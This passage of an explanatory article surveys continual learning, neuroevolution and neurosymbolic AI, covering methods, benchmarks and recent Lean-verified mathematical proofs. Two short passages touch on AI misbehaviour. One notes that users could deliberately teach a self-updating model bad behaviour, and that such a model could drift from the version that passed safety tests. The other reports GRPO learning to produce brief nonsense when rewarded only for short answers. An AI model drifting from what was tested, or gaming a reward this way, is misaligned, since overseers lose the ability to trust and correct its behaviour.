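Researchers put these blocks into an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which then learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot the first language when it learned the second. With three levels of blocks, it scored nearly as well as when it learned only one language. Hope also answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test with ten million tokens of text. GPT-4 fails on that test at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but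 the comparison favours Hope because it had extra training for the task.

Ordinary transformers were still better at recalling details from short texts, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He said a truly continual learner would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it faces. Ali Behrouz, who led the research, doubted that the results were enough for continual learning.

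Nested Learning also poses a practical problem. Companies run LLMs cheaply by processing many users' requests together through the same weights. If Hope updates nearly all its weights in each session, every user needs a separate copy of those weights.

### Self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation tries to move what a model learned in one session into its weights. Patel describes it as follows:

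1. A model works through a long session, and its context fills with what it has learned. This version is the teacher.
2. The same model without that context attempts a real task. This version is the student.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the possible next tokens.
4. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

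A common loss is Σ p_S log(p_S / p_T), added up over the student's answer, where p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for each possible token. Suppose the teacher learned in the session that a company writes to its clients in German. At the first word of a letter, the student gives German a probability of 0.1 and English 0.9, and the teacher gives the reverse. The loss is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76. The loss is zero where the two agree, so the update concentrates on what the session changed.

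Training on the session's transcript would instead teach the model to repeat everything in it, including what doesn't matter. Self-distillation gives feedback on every token without an outside score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a checkable result and usually gives one score for a whole attempt. But once the student makes a mistake, the teacher's feedback on the rest of the answer becomes less useful. Patel suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onward.

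Patel gives no test results for the method, which helps only if the teacher has learned correctly. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often kept wrong early beliefs despite feedback. Distilling such a session would train the mistake into the weights.

### Simulated practice

Patel's more speculative suggestion is "dreaming", in which an AI builds a simulation of its work and trains on it. He points to EfficientZero, which could probably beat a novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. It simulated dozens of moves for every real one. Patel acknowledges that simulating a workplace is much harder than simulating a game.

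In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because the real world is vastly more complex than any simulation. He and Patel disagree less than it seems. Javed, Sutton's former student, objects mainly to simulators that people build and have to correct. He thinks agents should practise in models they have learned from their own experience, which is close to dreaming and to the world models LeCun wants. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of practice teaches an LLM the skills of a particular job.

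### Oak Lab, Anthropic and the 2026 prediction

Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton calling today's deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab aims to build agents that never stop learning, and its long-term target is a trillion-weight system that runs on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current memory chips but hopes it will be feasible in five to ten years.

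The founders think no system can learn everything in advance, because the world contains many other agents as complex as itself. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with two changes. The first gives every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. In the two-weight example, a step size near zero for the first weight would have the same effect as the elastic penalty. The second keeps adding new random units, as continual backpropagation does. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model this way from the start, because the model must learn how to learn as well as what to know.

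Oak Lab has not yet shown that this works at the scale of an LLM. The published evidence for continual backpropagation concerns loss of plasticity, so Sutton's claim about forgetting depends mainly on step sizes.

Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic about existing methods. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

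| | View of the gap | Proposed remedy | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | The main thing LLMs lack | Move lessons from sessions into an LLM's weights | In 2025: a first version in 2026, human-level ability perhaps 5 to 10 years later |
| Sutton and Javed | LLMs cover 20–25% of intelligence | New models that learn continually from the start | Much better continual learning within a couple of years |
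| Amodei and Douglas | Easier to close than it looks | None named in these remarks | Douglas: a satisfying solution in 2026 |

Patel shortened his broader forecast for AI in November 2026.

By early December, no leading laboratory appeared to have released a general-purpose LLM that updates its weights from one user's work. If that is what Douglas meant by a satisfying solution, the prediction seems to have failed. However, "satisfying" could mean something else, and laboratories may have unreleased methods.

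Some deployed models did update. The coding tool Cursor retrained its autocomplete feature, Tab, on data from more than 400 million requests a day, using which suggestions users accepted. Javed thinks Composer, Cursor's coding model, was updating too. Both depend on huge numbers of people teaching the model the same thing, whereas Patel and Javed want a model that learns one user's work. Customers can also fine-tune Google's Gemini models by adding small trainable layers to frozen weights, but this suits small changes and happens in separate training runs.

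Laboratories also have reasons for caution that better algorithms would not remove. A model that changes after release may no longer match the one that passed its safety tests, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January. Users could also deliberately teach it bad behaviour.

### Can notes and long contexts do the job?

Deployed assistants mostly remember by other means, such as storing facts about a user in a file, searching documents, and summarising their own work when the context fills up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that better versions of these methods would be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write short memories that it always keeps in context and longer documents that it can look up. Laboratories could train it to write good notes by scoring how well a fresh copy of the model performs with them.

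The essay's example is a model with room for a million tokens. If it reserves half for the current task, completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each one, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the lab may have released a better model that can compress the old notes. On this view, notes supply the knowledge specific to a job, while general improvement comes from new releases. Patel replies that notes can't pass on skills. He compares relying on them to having a student try the saxophone once and write down what went wrong for the next beginner.

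Asawa and colleagues tested context and notes in six fields, including software engineering, forecasting and poker. Each task is a series of related problems, and a system can do better on later ones by discovering something hidden, such as a database's odd naming rules. They measured how much of the possible improvement each system achieved. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

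| Model | How it remembers | Share of possible gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises long histories | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
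| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. Full context did beat notes and ACE, but Mem0 gained as much with the same model. Even the best system missed about three-quarters of the possible gain. The study tested no weight updates, so it does not show that they would capture the rest, and stronger models have appeared since.

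A newer test found that memory made agents faster but not clearly better. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems, and another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with memory. The researchers ran most comparisons only once, so small differences mean little.

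Thirty minutes was often long enough for an agent without memory to rediscover what the agent with memory already knew. The result is therefore weak evidence about jobs where the useful lessons take months to learn, the kind that concerns Patel. Neither study included a direct test, which would compare weight updates with notes in the same model over months of one company's work.

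## Neuroevolution

Most continual-learning methods that update weights use gradient descent. Neuroevolution uses trial and error instead. It makes altered copies of a network, scores each copy on a task, and uses the scores to produce the next version. Like Hebbian rules, it needs no backward pass, and it also needs no information about what happens inside the network.

Researchers now use evolutionary search on three different things:

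| What evolves | What the search changes | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in a network of fixed design | Evolution strategies |
| Structure | Which units and connections exist | NEAT |
| Programs | Source code, which an LLM rewrites | AlphaEvolve |

Neuroevolution originally meant evolving both the weights and the structure of neural networks. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) defines it as the artificial evolution of neural networks by genetic algorithms, which let the best members of a population reproduce with random changes.

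### NEAT: evolving the structure

Most early systems fixed a network's structure and evolved only its weights. Stanley and Miikkulainen's method, NEAT, evolves both. The main difficulty is crossover, which combines two parents into one child. Suppose one parent has hidden units A, B and C, and the other has the same units in the order C, B, A. The two networks compute the same thing, but a child that takes its first two units from the second parent and its last from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. Ten hidden units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

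NEAT gives every new connection a number when it first appears, so crossover can match genes that have the same origin. A new unit usually lowers a network's score until its weights have adapted, so NEAT also sorts similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves. It starts with no hidden units and adds them gradually, which keeps the search small. On a standard test, balancing poles on a moving cart, Stanley and Miikkulainen found NEAT five times faster than the best fixed-structure method.

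Those networks were tiny. In 2018, Google researchers evolved the structure of an image classifier that set a record on ImageNet, but they trained the weights of every candidate with backpropagation.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Evolution strategies (ES) date from the 1960s and evolve only weights. The modern version keeps one parent network and repeats three steps:

1. It makes N copies of the parent and adds random noise to every weight of each copy.
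2. It runs each copy on the task and records one score.
3. It averages the noise, giving more weight to the copies that scored well, and moves the parent in that direction.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate as

g = (1 / Nσ) Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where θ is the parent's weights, εᵢ is the i-th list of random numbers, σ is the size of the noise and F is the score. The parent then moves by a small multiple of g. On average, g is the gradient of the mean score of the noisy copies.

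Suppose a network has one weight w, and its score is −(w − 3)², which is highest at w = 3. The parent is at w = 1, where the true slope is 4. With σ = 0.5 and two copies whose noise is 1 and −1:

| Noise ε | Copy's weight | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −6.25 | 6.25 |

The last column adds up to 4, and dividing by Nσ = 2 × 0.5 = 1 gives 4, the true slope. A step size of 0.1 moves the parent to 1.4 and raises its score from −4 to −2.56. Using only the first copy would have given −2.25 / 0.5 = −4.5, which has the wrong sign, so practical versions use mirrored pairs like this one or subtract the average score.

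### Why noise should defeat it, and why it often doesn't

Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to copies of a network and use each copy's score to update the weights. In a network with billions of weights, nearly all of that noise points in directions unrelated to the gradient. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that when the score changes linearly with the weights, an average update moves a distance α along the gradient and about α√((d − 1)/N) in other directions, where d is the number of weights, N is the number of copies and α is the step size. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the movement in other directions is about 15,000 times the movement along the gradient. Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in one backward pass, whereas each copy in ES provides only one score.

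A model with more weights is not always harder to optimize, however. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a simple model every input twice doubles its weights without making the problem harder. Pretrained LLMs may be an extreme case, because fine-tuning mostly has to adjust abilities they already have.

Averaging also removes more of the harm than of the benefit. Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through training, every copy began to score worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing can happen in the one-weight example. If the parent is at 2.8, its copies at 3.3 and 2.3 score −0.09 and −0.49, both worse than the parent's −0.04. The estimated slope still equals the true slope of 0.4, and a step size of 0.1 raises the parent's score to −0.026.

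The same thing happens in the large model because the copies are far from the parent and the update is short. With the settings used, each copy is about 84 from the parent, while the update moves the parent only about 7.6. The update keeps roughly half of a typical copy's movement along the gradient but only an eleventh of its sideways movement. If the damage from sideways movement grows with the square of the distance, the update does about 120 times less damage than a typical copy's movement. These figures assume that scores change smoothly with the weights. Scores actually jump around, which is why smaller noise made training slower even though it produced some copies that beat the parent.

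### What the method offers in return

Evolution strategies are easy to spread over many machines. If the machines share the seeds of their random-number generators, each can recreate the others' noise, so they need to exchange only scores rather than millions of gradient values.

The score also doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can depend on whether a program passes a test or on a comparison between separate answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to reward a model when its answer to a question agrees with what it says about its own knowledge, because standard backpropagation treats the two answers as independent examples.

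Long delays between action and reward also harm evolution strategies (ES) less than standard reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning tries out random actions, and the variance of its gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. ES adds noise once, to the weights, and uses only the total reward, so Salimans and colleagues expected it to do best on long tasks where early actions have lasting effects. Reinforcement learning can reduce its variance by estimating future rewards, but a poor estimate introduces bias.

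### Atari and walking robots, 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first prominent test of evolution strategies (ES) on deep networks. They trained networks on 51 Atari games for about an hour each, using 720 processor cores. With about the same amount of network computation, ES beat A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and lost on 28. It needed three to ten times as much game data to match A3C on most games.

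In OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), evolution strategies (ES) trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores, while the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C took about 10 hours on 32 cores. ES used 240 core-hours and A3C used 320, so most of the speedup came from using more cores at once. OpenAI also found that ES could be 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on MNIST, where backpropagation can compute the exact gradient.

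At Uber, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. Their genetic algorithm kept the best of about 1,000 networks, added noise to copies of them and repeated the process. Each network had more than four million weights. They compared it with ES and two reinforcement learning methods on 13 Atari games:

| Method | Game frames | Time | Estimated network operations | Games with the best score |
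|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 7–10 days | 1.25 billion | 3 |
| A3C | 1 billion | About 4 days | 1 billion | 4 |
| ES | 1 billion | About 1 hour | 250 million | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 billion | 1 hour on 720 cores, or 4 on a desktop | 250 million | 3 |

The times come from different hardware, and DQN saw only a fifth as many frames. More awkwardly for neuroevolution, purely random search beat DQN on three of the games and A3C on six. Such and colleagues concluded that some of the games might be easier than people had thought, which would make them a weaker test of evolution. On the humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as ES and did slightly worse.

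### Fine-tuning whole language models

For eight years, the largest networks in this line of work had only a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) then used ES to adjust every weight of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 altered copies per step. Miikkulainen, who helped create NEAT, was a coauthor.

The main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table compares ES with PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement learning methods for fine-tuning LLMs. For GRPO, it shows the better of two settings. All methods used the same number of training evaluations.

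| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outperformed its rivals on all seven models, although Qiu and colleagues tuned the rivals' settings separately for each model and used one ES setting for all of them. But Countdown is a narrow puzzle, and the lead shrinks on more ordinary tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 72.07% for plain ES, 73.53% for an improved version and 73.26% for GRPO. The improved ES also needed less time and memory than GRPO, even though GRPO trained only small added layers.

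Results conflict on whether ES has fewer side effects than GRPO. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes learned to produce brief nonsense unless they penalised the model for drifting from its original version. ES did not, and its models drifted less. But *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a later comparison by Hoy and colleagues in which ES moved the weights much farther than GRPO for similar accuracy, and changed behaviour more on unrelated tasks. Its effect on accuracy in other tests varied. ES may therefore be a poor choice for continual learning, where keeping old skills matters.

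Running many copies of a network is inefficient on graphics processors when each copy needs its own full set of altered weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. All the copies can then share the main calculation, with a small correction for each. Adding up the noise from many copies still changes the whole matrix.

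With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-weight model to 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO. It also raised a 14-billion-weight model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. GRPO needed too much memory to run on the larger model. Both models are from the RWKV family, whose recurrent design leaves more memory free for extra copies than a transformer does. On Qwen transformers, EGGROLL only roughly matched GRPO.

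Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, using whole-number arithmetic that does not suit backpropagation. With more than a million copies of the model per step, it reached 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained with basic gradient descent, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Evolution strategies are competitive with reinforcement learning for fine-tuning models of moderate size, though nobody has shown this on a leading LLM. For pretraining, they are far from working at scale.

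### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves programs. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. The system then runs a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes:

1. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
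2. An LLM proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop repeats.

To avoid filling the database with near-identical programs, the system can keep separate populations, called islands, or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. It also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models. But it works only where code can score the result, and designing the scoring takes skill. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

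Open versions of AlphaEvolve soon followed, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open version, built on openly available models, equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains LLMs on records of successful changes to make them better at proposing new ones.

Evolutionary search using LLMs is arguably a revival of neuroevolution because it has a population, variation, selection and protection for unusual designs, much as NEAT's species protect new structures. Techniques for collecting solutions that are both good and different also matured partly in the neuroevolution community, and Such and colleagues recommended them for deep networks in 2017. Unlike older systems, LLMs can propose changes that are likely to make sense.

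The objection to counting AlphaEvolve as neuroevolution is that no neural network evolves. The LLM that proposes the changes learned by backpropagation, and its weights usually stay fixed during the search. AlphaEvolve's closest ancestor is genetic programming, the direct evolution of programs, which John Koza popularised in the 1990s. AlphaEvolve could write code that defines a network, but the candidate networks would normally still learn by gradient descent. By the definitions used here, mainstream AI has absorbed evolutionary search, while neuroevolution in its original sense remains dormant. Fine-tuning with evolution strategies looks more like the start of a revival because it evolves the weights.

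### The argument from natural evolution

Many supporters of evolutionary methods argue that because natural evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or planning, a similar search on computers should be able to do the same. The philosopher David Chalmers made a version of this argument in 2010, adding that human engineers should be able to do at least as well as a blind process.

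The usual objection to neuroevolution is the amount of computation it would need. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. The largest AI training runs that outsiders had estimated by 2025 used roughly 5 × 10²⁶, so repeating evolution would take about 200 trillion times as much computation. Cotra's estimate is very rough and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

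Supporters can reply that evolution was wasteful. It selected for survival and reproduction, not intelligence, and most of its computation went into creatures such as worms and insects. Engineers can select for the abilities they want and start from a trained LLM. That could enormously reduce the computation needed, but nobody knows by how much. Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't settle how likely it is to produce intelligence. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012, intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never does so elsewhere.

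The precedent also fits ES badly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution must have shaped the brain's general structure and learning rules, with much of the detail coming from experience. This is closer to NEAT, or to a search for better learning rules, than to adjusting an LLM's individual weights. OpenAI itself wrote that ES has "very little to do with biological evolution".

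## Neurosymbolic systems

AlphaEvolve is also a neurosymbolic system, because it combines a neural network with software that works with explicit symbols and rules. Supporters of such systems think neural networks need this kind of software to reason reliably, but they disagree about where in the system it should go.

### Symbols, rules and variables

A symbol is a mark that stands for something, such as a word or a digit. A rule turns some symbols into others. Many rules contain placeholders called variables, and variable binding means attaching a particular value to a variable. In the rule "if x is the parent of y, then y is the child of x", binding x to Ada and y to Ben gives "Ben is the child of Ada". The rule works just as well for names nobody has used before.

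Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that ordinary neural networks do not reliably learn rules that hold for any input. In his best-known test, a network was trained to copy binary numbers but saw only even ones, which end in 0. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so the weights from the last digit never changed, and the last output unit learned to always give 0. When shown 7 (0111), the network tends to output 6 (0110). A person who had seen the same examples would guess that the output equals the input.

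The failure depends on the network's design. A network that applied the same weights to every digit would pass. Attention in a transformer can copy any token from one place to another, which comes close to binding a variable. Defenders of symbols can answer that sharing weights this way builds part of the rule in beforehand.

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught networks commands such as "walk twice", along with the single word "jump". The networks got only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" right. In 2023 they trained an ordinary transformer on thousands of small tasks in which the meanings of words changed from task to task, and it got nearly all of these commands right. So networks can learn to combine familiar words in new ways, given suitable training.

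The argument has since moved from whether networks can follow rules to how often they break them. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, cites a 2024 test in which LLMs broke logical rules in 29% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, took an Apple paper from June 2025 as proof that even reasoning models are unreliable. In that paper, the models' accuracy collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. But ten disks take 1,023 moves, and a person writing them out would probably make mistakes too. Models that can write and run code can solve the puzzle with a program of a few lines.

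### Kautz's six designs

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems by how they combine their neural and symbolic parts. The examples below mostly follow a copy of Wikipedia's article *Neuro-symbolic AI*.

| Kautz's label | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | A network takes in symbols and gives out symbols | Any LLM |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic search calls a network for guidance | AlphaGo |
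| Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a reasoner takes over | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | A symbolic program makes the training data for a network | A network trained on algebra that a program has solved |
| Neuro with Symbolic as a subscript | Logical rules shape the network or its loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
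| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic reasoner as it works | ChatGPT with the calculation service Wolfram Alpha |

The top row includes every LLM, so by the broadest definition the field succeeded long ago and the label means little. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Three designs matter most for judging whether the idea is dormant: a network that calls a symbolic tool, a network that guides a solver, and logic built into the network or its training.

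### Guided search: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) proves theorems in plane geometry. A person first writes the problem in a formal language, and then a loop runs:

1. A symbolic engine applies geometric rules and algebra until it can deduce nothing new.
2. If the goal is among the deductions, the proof is finished.
3. If not, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine starts again with it.

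Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine's rules don't produce a proof from the triangle alone. The model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

AlphaGeometry's neural network learned from about 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs, which the researchers produced by running its symbolic engine on random diagrams. The system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the previous best program solved 10 and an average gold medallist about 26. The engine alone solved 14. Shiven Sinha and colleagues then combined such an engine with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 without a network. Geometry suits symbolic methods unusually well, so the network's share of the 25 is smaller than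 it first appears.

DeepMind's AlphaProof covers other kinds of mathematics. It works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The network suggests the next step of a proof, Lean rejects the step or returns what remains to prove, and a tree search explores the promising branches. Each finished proof becomes training data for the network, so Lean also supplies the reward. Krywko (2025) reports in *DeepMind's latest* that AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, one point short of gold. Some problems took AlphaProof up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

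A year later, general LLMs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores within the contestants' time limit. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and used no proof checker, so problems at that level did not require a symbolic component.

### Learned programs: DreamCoder

In AlphaGeometry people wrote the rules. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learns some of its own. It begins with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each given as examples of inputs and outputs, and it repeats three phases:

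1. **Wake.** It searches for a program that solves each task, with a neural network suggesting which parts of the language to try first.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for pieces that several programs share and adds them to the language as new functions.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network on its past solutions and on random programs written in the enlarged language.

Suppose two programs have ten parts each and share seven. Storing the shared piece once takes seven parts, and each program then needs only a call to it and its own three parts, so the total falls from 20 parts to 15. The search space shrinks far more. There are about 10 trillion ten-part sequences of 20 building blocks, but once the shared piece becomes a 21st block, each program is only four parts long, and there are 194,481 four-part sequences.

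On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. With the competition's full allowance of computing time, it solved 84.3%, slightly ahead of the best entrant's 82.4%. It also rediscovered basic programming tools, such as a function that applies an operation to every item in a list.

DreamCoder's rules are symbols that the system found for itself, and a person can read them. But its search works only when the starting language fits the task and the programs are short. LLMs can now write much longer programs in ordinary programming languages because they were trained on so many of them. Later work, such as MIT's LILO, used an LLM to propose programs and kept DreamCoder's idea of a growing library.

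### Logic inside the training loop: DeepProbLog

Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced DeepProbLog in 2018. It connects a neural network to a logic program and trains the network by passing the error back through the logic. In the standard test, the system trains on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum.

Suppose the right sum is 1. For simplicity, let the network consider only 0 and 1. It gives the first image a probability of 0.6 of being a 0 and 0.4 of being a 1, and the second image 0.7 and 0.3. The logic program contains the rule for addition, so it lists the ways to reach 1 and adds up their probabilities:

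P(sum = 1) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46

The loss is −ln 0.46 = 0.78. The total rises 0.7 times as fast as the probability that the first image is a 1, but only 0.3 times as fast as the probability that it is a 0. Backpropagation therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 1. After many pairs, the network learns to recognise digits without ever having seen one labelled.

With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of the sums right, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network. With 3,000 pairs, the figures were 92.2% and 78.3%. Supplying the rule for addition saves data because the ordinary network has to learn to add as well as to read handwritten digits.

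### What the checker did in the proofs of 2026

The best evidence for joining networks to symbolic software has since come from mathematics. A proof in Lean is a kind of program, and a small core called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from earlier theorems and a few axioms. The kernel does not check whether a theorem is interesting or whether the formal statement matches what people meant. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard question into a trivial one.

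On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximate solution to such a problem can be extremely hard to find. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

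OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes three stages of work on ten results published earlier. The model found the arguments, people and the model wrote them up, and the model then translated them into Lean. The October release seems to have followed a similar order, since OpenAI had formalised many of the proofs but not all, and promised more formalisations as it obtained them. The network therefore supplied the ideas and wrote the Lean code, and the kernel made it certain that the code has no gaps.

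That certainty mattered especially for Unique Games. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Lean's certificate meant mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they knew why. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, marks which results have such a certificate and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

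Google DeepMind's result of 2 December had a similar division of labour. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this fails in many larger number systems, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how class groups behave on average. DeepMind's system Cogentic proved one case, that the part of the class group called the 5-torsion has an average size of exactly 2 in number systems called imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had settled the matching case for 3 in 1971. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the agents found the proof under the guidance of the number theorist Carlo Pagano. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) ("Google's hidden Gemini 4 cracks a Fields Medal-level problem") reports that Cogentic then wrote the whole Lean version. DeepMind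 says that this version rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, but it had not published the code by 5 December, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026).

People still have to read the formal statement, but that is a small job. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader checking the translation of OpenAI's ten earlier results has to go through twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

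A checker can also work inside the search, as Lean does in AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Most of the success therefore came from combining a capable LLM with a reliable checker.

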